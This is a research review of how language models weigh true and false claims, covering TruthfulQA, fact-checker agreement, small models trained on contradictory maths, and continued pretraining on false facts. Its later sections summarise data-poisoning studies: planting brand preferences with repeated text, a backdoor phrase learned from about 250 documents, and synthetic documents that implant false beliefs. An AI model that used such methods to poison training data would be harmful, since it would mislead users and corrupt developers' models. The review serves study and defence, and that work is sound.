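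Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, studied the reversal in 63 base models from 16 families. Among smaller models, TruthfulQA scores tended to fall as scores on a test of everyday reasoning rose, but above a certain size both rose together. The turning point ranged from about 0.1 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another. It is hard to locate precisely even for Pythia, the family with the best data, where the estimate is 3.5 billion but the uncertainty range extends to 13.4 billion, which is larger than any Pythia model.

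When models in a family are trained on the same text, a rise in scores with size can't come from differences in how often each claim appeared, so plain frequency matching doesn't obviously explain it. Truthful-source inference can explain it, but so can source imitation, because a larger model may be better at recognizing that a question resembles one from a quiz or fact-check.

Two model families, Phi and Qwen3, showed no decline at any size. Amin credits their carefully selected training data but acknowledges that Qwen's developers also changed other parts of training. Even if data selection was responsible, it could have worked simply by removing copies of the myths. TruthfulQA's questions and reference answers have also been public since 2021, so later models may have been trained on them.

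The wording of TruthfulQA's answer options can also give away which answer is true. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a two-answer version, but it has a similar weakness. According to *Judging by the Cover*, a basic classifier can tell its true answers from its false ones using six surface features, including length, hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation. Careful writers often hedge and deny claims, so these features can act as cues to the source. A model that picks the true option may therefore be recognising a style without knowing the fact.

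### Agreement with fact-checkers

*Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google, measures models against reliable sources. It uses 20,871 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed, such as the Indian rumour that scribbling on a banknote makes it invalid. The fact-checks came only from publishers that had passed the yearly assessment of the International Fact-Checking Network, which covers fairness and openness about sources and funding. About 14,000 of the claims had a clear verdict of true or false, and false claims outnumbered true ones seven to one.

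The team asked three sizes of PaLM-2, a Google model, whether each claim was true, giving them the date and country of the fact-check but requiring them to answer from memory. Because a model could score well by rejecting everything, the main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true claims accepted and the share of false claims rejected. Guessing would score 50% on this measure.

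| PaLM-2 size | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XXS | 5% | 96% | 51% |
| S | 67% | 77% | 72% |
| L | 83% | 77% | 80% |

The smallest model answered "no" to nearly everything. The largest model accepted more true claims than the middle-sized one, and both rejected 77% of false claims. The largest was therefore better at telling the two apart, since a model that had only become more inclined to say "yes" would have accepted more false claims too. But it did no better than the middle-sized model on rumours that fact-checkers have rejected, where a widespread claim and a reliable source are most likely to conflict.

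Bashlovkina and colleagues define trusted source alignment as a tendency to agree with trusted publishers on controversial or uncertain matters. A model can agree with them without giving their claims extra weight. PaLM-2's training text may have contained more copies of a correction than of the rumour it corrected, especially if the rumour spread mainly through private messages or videos. The prompt may also have helped, because "Is it true that" is a natural opening for a fact-check and so could act as a source cue. The team did not count how often each rumour and its correction appeared in the training text, which Google has not published.

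OLMo's training text is public, so researchers could make such a count there. For each rumour, they would need the number of documents that assert it, the number that reject it, and some record of how accurate each group of writers is on other subjects. A search for names or phrases can't separate the two groups, because a fact-check repeats the rumour to refute it. A person or program would have to judge what each document asserts. Mozafari and colleagues list claims among the things they hope to study next.

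## Small models trained from scratch on contradictory text

Researchers who write their own training text can control how often a claim appears and who repeats it, which they can't do with text from the web. This is usually practical only for small models and artificial subjects. Krestnikov wrote training text that solves the same school mathematics problems both correctly and incorrectly, and measured which solutions a model comes to favour.

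### Every problem solved twice

The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, worked out step by step. Each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, one document might simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 15, while another contains an error in the last step and ends with 2x + 11. These experiments test whether a true answer has any advantage over a false one when both are equally common. They can't test whether a model weighs its sources, because the documents have no authors or source cues.

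In one version of the corpus, each wrong solution contains its own random mistake. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem follows the same false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, which turns a(b + c) into ab + c. These wrong solutions are consistent with one another, like repetitions of a folk myth.

A random error can take twelve forms in an average problem. A model may split the half of its probability that it gives to wrong answers among these forms, as in the earlier example with five wrong answers. The correct solution then beats each wrong one in a pairwise comparison, even if the model has no real preference for it.

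Krestnikov therefore relies on the summed share, using a full list of the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all the listed wrong solutions).

On this measure, frequency matching scores exactly 50%.

### Random mistakes and consistent ones

The table gives averages over four training runs at each size.

| Parameters | Random mistakes: summed share of the correct solution | Random mistakes: one-against-one comparisons won by the correct solution | Coherent false rule: summed share of the correct solution |
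|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the mistakes in the training text were random, the largest of these models gave the correct solution 59.0% of the time, nine points more than frequency matching would predict. A model of the same size trained on a second corpus, in which each problem appears with only one solution, did so 59.4% of the time.

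The low shares for the smaller models come partly from the measure. Small models assign some probability to wrong solutions that were absent from their training text, and the sum includes all of them. After training on text without mistakes, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct solution only 64% of the listed probability, compared with 99.7% for one with 86 million. Results on the main corpus therefore can't show whether small models have a weak preference for the truth. On the second corpus, the preference was already visible at 12 million parameters.

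The correct solution had no advantage over a coherent false rule at any model size. Its share fell slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

Krestnikov found something similar with 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. One set of altered paragraphs replaced names consistently, so France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on an even mixture of original and altered text preferred the original version of a new paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. The one-against-one comparison is fair here because each paragraph had only one altered version.

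In the compression experiment, models did prefer the correct solution to one consistent false rule. This rule added a single stored number to the first multiplication in a calculation and left the remaining steps correct. The 86-million-parameter models preferred the correct solution 56% of the time, and the smallest models 62.6%. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception, so it is unclear which features of a false rule make models as likely to prefer it as the correct one.

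The first version of the paper reported that correct solutions gained a large advantage when the false side used several rules instead of one. The smallest models preferred the correct solution in 47% of comparisons with one false rule and in 79% with two. The summed share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the apparent gain came from splitting the false side's probability between two rules. The current version withdraws this claim, along with the claims that models of every size prefer correct answers to random mistakes and that coherent errors do better than the truth.

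If wrong answers differ from one another, the true answer can still be more probable than any single wrong one, and this can affect what a model says. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out solutions, always choosing the most probable next character, those trained with random mistakes solved 52.8% of new problems and those trained with coherent rules solved 35.5%. This gap doesn't prove that the models gave correct solutions more probability in total.

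### True answers in the minority

Krestnikov also varied the share of solutions that followed the coherent false rule, using the smallest models and the second corpus. When the share was 60%, the models gave the false answer a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of comparisons. This rose to 90% of comparisons when the share was 80%.

These percentages are shares of problems. A perfect frequency matcher trained on the 60% mixture would rank the false answer higher on every problem. An imprecise one could produce the 72% figure, because its errors would sometimes put the correct answer ahead, so the figure doesn't mean that the models exaggerated the majority. The experiment shows that, at least in models this small, a modest advantage in frequency is enough for a coherent falsehood to rank above the correct answer in most comparisons.

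Random mistakes gave a different result. In another experiment, the 86-million-parameter models read one, two or four different wrong solutions for every correct one.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share under frequency matching | Measured share of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

With four wrong solutions to every correct one in the training text, the models favored the correct solution well beyond its one-in-five share. Differences in length explain part of this, but the correct solution still got 31.4% on problems where all solutions were equally long. Although there were only two training runs at each ratio, this is a clear departure from frequency matching, and the models had no information about sources.

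Any test of source reliability has to account for whether the false claims agree with each other. If a reliable minority of sources is correct and an unreliable majority makes scattered mistakes, the model may assign more probability to the truth because the mistakes are hard to predict, even if it doesn't use information about the source. The knuckle-cracking example avoids this problem because all ninety forum posts make the same false claim.

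### Mistakes that a model can predict

A model can work out a wrong answer from the problem if the error follows a coherent rule, but not if it is random. To test whether this explains the difference between the two kinds of error, Krestnikov trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on text in which half the solutions were correct. In one corpus, the wrong answers were chosen at random. In another, they came from adding one of ten fixed offsets to the result of a multiplication, with the offset determined by the last digit of one number in the problem. A model can learn this pattern much as it would learn a lookup table. Two further corpora made the pattern harder by basing the offset on the sum of two or three digits. Scoring used the same list of possible wrong answers for all four corpora, about 17 or 18 per problem.

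| How the text chose the wrong answer | Summed share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By the sum of two or three digits (models up to 474 million parameters) | 47.6–49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.1–44.7% |

The truth lost its advantage as the wrong answers became easier to predict. With a single coherent rule, which Krestnikov scored against the one wrong answer it produced, the result was 49.3% to 50.7%, as in the smaller models.

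The correct answer still held 65% of the probability in the 474-million-parameter models when compared only with the wrong answer that the false pattern picked out. A share below 50% across the whole list therefore does not mean that the models came to prefer that pattern. The rest of the lost probability went to other wrong answers on the list, perhaps only because these models were less sure of their arithmetic. The corpora also contained different problems, so one may have been easier to learn from than another.

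These experiments have other limits. The models with more than a billion parameters were trained at most twice per condition, and each run covered less than half of its corpus. A GPT-2-style network with 413 million parameters barely preferred correct text to random mistakes (51.2%), so the effect may depend on a network's design. The exact measure needs a complete list of possible mistakes, which nobody can write for ordinary prose. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

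Another result bears on the theory that training on prediction favors truth when later text depends on it, as repair contracts depend on whether a bridge is really closed. Krestnikov extended the coherent-error problems with steps that checked the answers against another kind of problem. The correct solution then won 71% of comparisons in the smallest models and 60.5% in those with 86 million parameters, up from roughly half. The theory predicts an increase, but the paper reports only one-against-one comparisons for this condition, so splitting could explain this gain too.

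### Truthful sources as a group

Joshi and colleagues assigned authors to their training text to test another part of their persona hypothesis, that a model can group truthful sources together only if those sources have something in common. No source is right about everything, so to group them a model needs some link between, say, a health agency that is right about vaccines and an encyclopedia that is right about geography.

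Part of the evidence comes from a classifier that used Alpaca's internal activity to predict, with some success, whether the model's next answer would be truthful. The classifier did no better than chance on activity from the instruction, which was the same for every question, and improved as Alpaca processed the question. It also beat chance within five of the six largest categories of TruthfulQA, so it wasn't relying only on some topics being easier than others.

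They then fine-tuned copies of Alpaca, training each further on a small set of examples. One copy learned true answers to four fifths of the TruthfulQA questions and another learned false answers. Two control copies learned answers to ordinary trivia questions or web searches. All four copies answered the remaining 164 TruthfulQA questions and 83 questions about misconceptions from a different benchmark.

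| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| Trivia | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| Web searches | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Knowing that blood type has no effect on personality doesn't help answer a question about climate, so Joshi and colleagues conclude that training on true answers activated a general truthful persona. Training on a fifth of the questions worked as well as training on four fifths, which suggests that Alpaca already had many of the correct answers and learned when to give them.

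However, the model could have improved on TruthfulQA by learning to contradict the question. As the paper acknowledges, many of the benchmark's questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right reply. On the other benchmark, training on true answers raised the score by only five points, with a margin of error of about ten points on each score. The drop after training on false answers was much clearer, but a habit of agreeing with popular beliefs would explain it as well as an untruthful persona would.

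Joshi and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on equations so that they could control what the sources had in common. Each equation begins with the name of its source, called an agent. Every operation has two interpretations. One agent might read a symbol as addition and get 5 from 3 and 2, while another reads it as subtraction and gets 1. For each operation, the researchers picked one interpretation at random and labelled it true. Truthful agents use the true interpretation at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents use it at most 20% of the time.

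The main test had seven agents and four operations. Agents A, B and C used all four operations in the training text, while D, E, F and G used only three. The researchers then asked the network to complete equations in which D, E, F and G used the fourth operation. This tests whether a network can infer a source's reliability on a new subject from its record on others.

In one set of training data, A and B were truthful about all four operations and C was untruthful about all four. The network then gave mostly true answers about the fourth operation for G, who had been truthful about the other three, and mostly false answers for D, who had been untruthful about them. In a second set, A, B and C were each truthful about only two operations, with little overlap, and the network gave false answers even for G. Of those three agents, the one most similar to G was untruthful about the fourth operation,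 and the network seems to have copied that agent.

Claim frequency can't explain the false answers for D in the first data set. Two of the three agents who used the fourth operation were truthful, so about 63% of the equations with that operation in the training text had true answers. The network still gave false answers for D because of D's record elsewhere. It had learned which sources are reliable and applied this to a new subject, which a model must be able to do before it can favour reliable sources.

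But the network used this ability to imitate, predicting D's errors as readily as G's correct answers. Every equation named an agent, so the experiment included no neutral prompt. The researchers also assigned the word "true" at random, so it has little meaning here. Swapping the labels would make the liars count as truth-tellers, and vice versa, without changing the network. Nothing in the equations makes one group the natural default except, perhaps, its size.

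### True statements that appear together

Real documents rarely begin with a code name for their author. Ravfogel and colleagues removed the agents and kept only a link between the truth of neighbouring statements. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that can classify the first claim as false will predict the second one better.

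They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labeled the events. About 2% of the events were labeled "certainly false", and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support for the hypothesis because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would contain a "false" event. The count shows that denials cluster, but it provides little evidence about whether a writer's errors do.

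The artificial training data implements the hypothesis directly. Each example gives a subject and its attribute, then a second subject and its attribute. One example might pair France's capital with Paris and then Churchill's nationality with British. In 99% of the examples in the main experiment, both attributes are correct. In the other 1%, a program picks both at random. Recognising from the first pair whether an example is correct or random helps to predict the second pair, but only by about 0.08 bits per example on average. The benefit would be one full bit if half of the examples were false.

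A single-layer network learned this data in two phases. Within the first 1,000 training batches, it memorised the facts and predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even when the first was false. The second phase came only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, when a simple classifier using a weighted sum of the network's internal values could distinguish true first statements from false ones. Researchers call this a linear truth encoding. At about the same time, the network became less confident in the correct second attribute after a false first statement.

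In a simplified version of the network, Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how this happens:

1. The network recalls the attribute it has memorised for the first subject and combines it with the attribute in the text.
2. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a short vector (a list of internal numbers). If they differ, both remain and the vector is longer.
3. A standard step called normalisation rescales every vector to the same length. This enlarges whatever else a short vector contains, including the prediction of the next attribute.
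4. The network is therefore confident after a true statement and hesitant after a false one.

The network thus detects falsehood by comparing a statement with the attribute it has memorized, which is the one that appeared most often in training. False attributes in this data are random, so none becomes common enough to replace the correct one, but a popular myth could. If most documents gave the same wrong capital for France, the network would presumably treat that capital as correct and Paris as the error. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the notion of truth that researchers have found in pretrained models as consistency with the majority of training examples. A truth encoding of this kind would not help a model favor claims from a reliable minority of sources.

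The encoding still appeared, though more slowly, when only one example in a thousand was false. The fully trained network did not develop it when no examples were false. Small networks trained on short factual sentences, again arranged so that true ones appeared together, also memorised the facts before they separated true from false.

The phases are less distinct in a large model. Ravfogel and colleagues gave each saved copy of Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained mostly on web text, four factual statements whose context was either all true or all false. They measured how often each copy completed the last statement correctly and how well a classifier could tell the two contexts apart, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

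| Training step | Correct completions | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Both measures rose together from early on, perhaps because web training data keeps introducing new facts. The team also found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia. The one-layer network therefore shows one way a truth encoding can arise, and large models may well develop theirs differently. A steady rise on this test may not carry over to harder claims, since Wen and colleagues found that OLMo3 kept switching between classifying claims by whether they are true and by whether they sound true.

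### Effects on what a model asserts

In both lines of work, a model separates true statements from false ones when the truth of one statement helps it predict another. The statements may be linked by a named source or by appearing in neighbouring sentences. Whether the model's own answers become more truthful depends on how it uses this distinction.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. A simple classifier could separate true from false statements in its middle and later layers with over 95% accuracy. They had the model complete sentences about which languages people speak, after either two true sentences or two false ones. The false sentences made the correct answer about 4.5 times less probable, even though the model encoded the difference between true and false. Next-word prediction rewards this behavior if false statements do appear together.

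The researchers then shifted the model's internal activity as it read, in the direction that leads from false statements to true ones. The probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even after false sentences. The truth encoding therefore influences what the model asserts, but in this test the researchers had to make this shift themselves, and they tested only one kind of fact.

Joshi and colleagues used classifiers to look for the true and the false result in their arithmetic networks' internal activity just before the networks answered. Whichever agent the equation named, they could recover the true result at least 92% of the time and the false result at least 79%, compared with less than half for the result of an unrelated operation. The networks seem to compute both answers and then output the one that fits the agent. If large models do this too, post-training could make them more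 truthful by changing which answer they output, without teaching them any new facts.

A model that recognises a speaker may not answer as that speaker would. In one test, Wen and colleagues gave OLMo3-32B about a hundred unremarkable facts about an unnamed historical figure. When the facts described Hitler, the model named him about 90% of the time from two trillion tokens of training onwards. But its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to another. Similarly, a model that reliably identifies a truthful kind of writer might use that knowledge at one checkpoint and not at the next.

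None of these tests shows what a model does when two claims conflict and nothing in the prompt favours either. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) came closer to that case in *Where Knowledge Collides*, though they didn't train models from scratch. They further trained four existing models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on short biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, the text included two biographies that disagreed about one detail, either a university or an employer. The researchers then gave the models a plain, unfinished sentence about the person to complete with that detail.

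The models gave the detail from the second biography for roughly half of the 1,000 people, as expected if neither version had an advantage. To see how a model arrived at an answer, Pham and colleagues read off its provisional prediction after each layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, confidence rose steadily until about layer 40, with or without conflicting biographies in the training data. After that, confidence fell in the model trained on conflicting biographies but kept rising in the comparison model trained without them. The other three models also showed the conflict only in their last few layers.

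The team then amplified the small components, called attention heads, that contributed most to the other version. This switched the answer in 84% to 99% of cases, so the model still contained both versions. When the conflicts were about real people and events, the same method worked in only 48% to 78% of cases, probably because these facts had already appeared many times in the pretraining data.

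Pham and colleagues also searched for a common set of attention heads that settles such conflicts regardless of subject. They did not find one, but their method was fairly coarse and could have missed it. Their results fit a simpler explanation, that the model stores the two claims separately and asserts whichever one the prompt activates more strongly. The two biographies were equally frequent and neither had a more reliable author, so the experiment does not show whether repetition or an author's record of accuracy would strengthen a claim more.

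## Adding repeated false claims to a model's training

Pham and colleagues' biographies described invented people who were new to the models, whereas false claims on the web mostly concern things already covered in a model's training data, often many times and often accurately. To test how repeated false claims affect what a model has already learned, researchers use continued pretraining, which is further next-word training of an existing model on new text. They write or select the text, so they control how often it repeats each false claim.

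### From a tenth of the text to all of it

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) paired well-established facts with plausible false answers. In the false versions, for example, the fastest animal is the tiger instead of the cheetah, and hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. They wrote both versions of each fact in several styles, including encyclopedia entries, news reports and forum posts. They then continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, solely on text about 52 such items. False versions made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of this text.

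About 25% to 35% of the models' replies to questions about these facts did not clearly match either answer. The last column of the table excludes such replies and is calculated as if they made up 30% of replies in every condition.

| False share of the new text | False answers, as a share of all replies | False answers, as a rough share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 7–13% |
| 50% | 27–33% | 39–47% |
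| 90% or 100% | 55–64% | 79–91% |

Up to the halfway point, the share of false answers roughly follows the share of false statements in the new text. If the model gave equal weight to every statement it had read, the new ones would hardly have changed the total, because its original training text must have named Paris as the capital of France far more often than this small corpus named Marseille. Recent text evidently counts for much more than old text, which fits what Chang and colleagues found about forgetting.

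Earlier knowledge still had some effect. At a 50% share of false claims, the models gave false answers slightly less often than true ones, and they occasionally gave the correct answer even when the new text never did. But these percentages are shares of replies, not the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. If a model's probabilities exactly matched the claim frequencies in the new text and it always gave its most probable answer, it would make no errors at a 10% share and would always be wrong at 90%. The gradual rise in false answers therefore suggests that some facts were displaced at lower shares than others.

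Models' preferences tended to stay much the same over a long stretch of training and then switch quickly to the false answer. When the training text was entirely false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. Churina and colleagues suggest that a false association stays latent until exposure reaches a critical level. A simpler explanation is possible. They tracked which of the two answers was ahead, so a steady narrowing of the gap would not show up until the false answer overtook the true one.

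The heaviest doses also damaged the models more generally. Early in training, a model could give a coherent explanation for a false answer, for example by saying that helium has four protons. Later it kept the false answer, but its explanations broke down into fragments and repetition. Scores on a test of everyday reasoning also fell sharply, far more than after comparable training on text without false claims. At high doses, the models may therefore have missed some correct answers because they had become worse at answering any question.

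### True and false statements side by side

In *Misinformation without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) surrounded their false claims with more ordinary facts. For their two smallest models, the training text stated the capital of each of 43 countries 465 times. For each of eleven of these countries, they added either 500 or 1,000 statements of a false capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", so 52% or 68% of the new statements about that country gave the false capital. They trained a comparison model on extra true statements instead.

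With 500 false statements, each of the two models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (eleven countries in each of three training runs). With 1,000, both preferred the false capital every time. False statements made up 52% of the total in the first condition and 68% in the second. If preference depended only on how often each claim appeared, a measure that records only which answer is ahead would show roughly this pattern, with a near tie at 52% and a clear winner at 68%.

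The probabilities support this interpretation. For the facts that the smallest model still got right after 500 false statements, the odds in favor of the true capital fell from about 100 million to one without false statements to 1.16 to one. For the facts it then got wrong, the false capital led by 1.35 to one. If the two answers share all the probability, the false capital has 46% in the first group and 57% in the second, close to its 52% share of the new statements. The agreement is approximate because these figures are averages over several countries and over the tokens in a name.

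The experiment used a very high proportion of false statements. In the run with 500 false statements per country, these statements made up about a fifth of all the training text, a larger share than any popular myth takes up on the web, and the models went through that text three times.

### From an answer to a decision

An answer to a direct question shows what a model asserts. A model internalises a claim if it also treats the claim as true when answering related questions. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a guessing game called Guess the Capital, which works as follows:

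1. A board shows eight city cards, including a country's true capital and the false one from the training text.
2. The model, which cannot see the whole board, answers seven yes-or-no questions. Each asks whether the country's capital is among four named cities.
3. A fixed rule picks the card that best fits the seven answers.

Eight models played the game after being trained on 1,000 false statements about each target country. In a direct test of completing sentences about the capital, they preferred the false answer in 95.8% to 100% of cases. Results for five of the models show that the false card did much worse in the game.

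| Model | False answer preferred in the direct test | False card chosen after true statements | False card chosen after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% |

The design of the game explains some of this difference. The cards are coded so that one wrong answer cannot change the result, and the false card usually needs at least three answers in its favour to beat the true one. But the gap also appeared in individual answers. On a single question that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false side on 42% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% after true statements.

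The training text may have been too uniform to have a broader effect. It stated each capital in five sentence patterns, and the direct test asked the models to complete similar sentences. A model could learn to finish "The capital of France is" with "Berlin" without losing most of what it had learned about France and Paris.

Training on false statements also caused errors with no obvious connection to the false capital. Gemma-2-9B chose the correct card on 88.1% of boards after training on true statements and on 61.7% after training on false ones, a fall of 26 points, but it chose the false card only 10 points more often. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, together they can point to a third city.

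After further training on true statements, the models' direct answers again followed the latest text, but their ability to use the facts did not always recover. Even where false statements had replaced the true ones, the models now preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. Yet they picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that received the same further training but had never read the false statements picked it 88.4% of the time. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, accuracy fell much less, from 88.8% to 82.7%.

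### What counts as one claim

Real misinformation usually combines several claims. During the 2019–20 Australian bushfires, Facebook posts reported that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police said they had taken legal action against 183 people and had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The posts changed both the number and what it referred to.

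Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages from such posts, mixed into other text so that they made up 1.76% of the total. They trained one comparison model on corrected versions of the posts and another on neutral text only. Each model answered twelve questions about the fires in each of three training runs, for a total of 36 answers. The model trained on the false posts asserted in 15 answers that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 for the model trained on corrected posts and 1 for the model trained on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 assertions were in response to questions that didn't mention arson.

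The number of answers that asserted the false claim ranged from two to eight out of twelve across runs. But the false posts had an effect at a much lower dose than in the capitals experiment, and the questions were neutral.

Only seven of the 15 assertions gave the number of people police had arrested as 183, while others gave it as 13 or 133. To find out which part of the posts was responsible, the researchers wrote new passages that combined either number with either description.

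| Passages in training | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0% | 0% |
| 183 people charged | 0% | 41.7% |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The models learned the story about arrests from the wording, with or without the inflated number. Each percentage comes from only twelve answers, so the difference between 58.3% and 66.7% means little.

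Anyone measuring claim frequency in a training corpus has to decide whether to count exact statements or the underlying story they share. Suppose one post reports 183 arson arrests, another 180 and a third "nearly 200". Counting exact statements gives three claims, each made once, but a model may learn a single claim made three times. The wrong figures in a body of misinformation may therefore vary as much as Krestnikov's random errors while the underlying story is as consistent as a coherent falsehood.

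### The number of false documents or their share

Doubling the amount of ordinary text in the training data halves the share of any false claim but leaves the number of copies unchanged. Large training collections therefore dilute the effect of misinformation if what a model learns depends on a claim's share of the text, but they offer little protection if it depends on the number of copies.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web text with a small addition that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroen over Renault. For each pair of companies, the addition consisted of 40 short questions and answers, repeated until they made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training text. The team then compared the probability of new statements praising the favoured company with the probability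 of the same statements with the names swapped. In models trained without the addition, the version praising the favoured company was more probable in 52% to 55% of comparisons.

At a share of 0.001%, the addition raised this preference by 3.0 points in a model with 65 million parameters and by 11.2 points in one with 1.3 billion. The larger model was also trained on about twenty times as much text, and therefore on twenty times as much of the addition. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so one can compare models trained on similar amounts of added text at very different shares.

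| Added text, in tokens | Share of all training text | Parameters | Rise in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 0.01% | 65 million | 9.5 points |
| 284,000 | 0.001% | 709 million | 11.1 points |
| 600,000 | 0.01% | 150 million | 16.0 points |
| 520,000 | 0.001% | 1.3 billion | 11.2 points |
| 2.6 million | 0.1% | 65 million | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 0.01% | 709 million | 17.6 points |
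| 6.0 million | 0.1% | 150 million | 20.1 points |
| 5.2 million | 0.01% | 1.3 billion | 18.7 points |

In three of the four pairs, all but the one with around half a million tokens, similar amounts of added text had similar effects even though its share of the training data differed tenfold. Above a few million tokens, more repetition made little difference. The amount of added text seems to matter more than its share, but the models in each pair also differ in size, which could hide or exaggerate an effect of share.

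Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same when they trained models to misbehave only on reading a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough to teach this to models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had read over twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Varying the amount of ordinary text for two of the model sizes also made little difference. Wider gaps between the added documents therefore did not prevent learning, at least over this range. This is some evidence against the threshold Chang and colleagues inferred from their forgetting curves, though learning to react to a phrase may differ from learning a fact.

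None of this contradicts frequency matching, which depends on a claim's share of the statements about the same matter, not its share of the entire training text. If a developer adds a million recipes to the hundred documents on knuckle-cracking, the myth's share of the text drops to almost nothing, but nine in ten statements about knuckle-cracking still support it. Ordinary web text probably contains few direct arguments about whether Citroen is better than Renault, so there was little to contradict the added copies.

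When a model's training data contains both true and false statements about a fact, the number of false statements and their share could each affect what the model asserts, and the experiments do not separate these effects. Churina and colleagues kept the total number of statements constant, so each additional false statement replaced a true one. Tian and Rizoiu kept the number of true statements constant, so doubling the false ones also raised their share. A better test would repeat a false claim about a capital city 500 times in every condition and pair it with 100, 500 or 2,500 true statements.

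Post-training reduced the effect on brand preferences. Graf and colleagues trained their models further on helpful dialogues that contained none of the added claims. At the highest share of added claims, this reduced the rise in preference from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. A repeated opinion can have a clear effect on a base model and almost none on the assistant made from it. However, the largest model was very small by current standards, and mild brand preferences may be easier to remove than beliefs about facts.

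### How likely the claim seemed before

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on much more false text. For each of 24 false claims, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. Another model turned this description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, which supported the claim and agreed with one another. The team mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained a separate copy of Llama for each claim.

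The claims varied in plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others contradicted reports that could have been in the training data, for example that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV league in 2022. Others were technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most extreme claims contradicted basic knowledge, for example that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

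For most claims outside the extreme group, the models used the falsehood in related tasks and defended it in argument. A model trained on the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when writing oven software. Telling a model that its training had included something false and to rely on common sense reduced its belief only slightly. Belief in the extreme claims was less robust. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to find the mistake in a passage.

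Slocum and colleagues measured each claim's initial plausibility by the probability that the model, before training on the false claims, gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most of their tests, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in how firmly the claims took hold. The model's own 1-to-10 rating of a claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

The false claim's initial probability may reflect claim frequency, since a model that has read the true statement thousands of times assigns a low probability to a false alternative. But the law of gravity also has consequences for orbits, tides and the length of the year, all of which conflict with the false version. The experiment doesn't show whether a low initial probability comes from many direct repetitions of the truth or from the true claim's connections to other facts.

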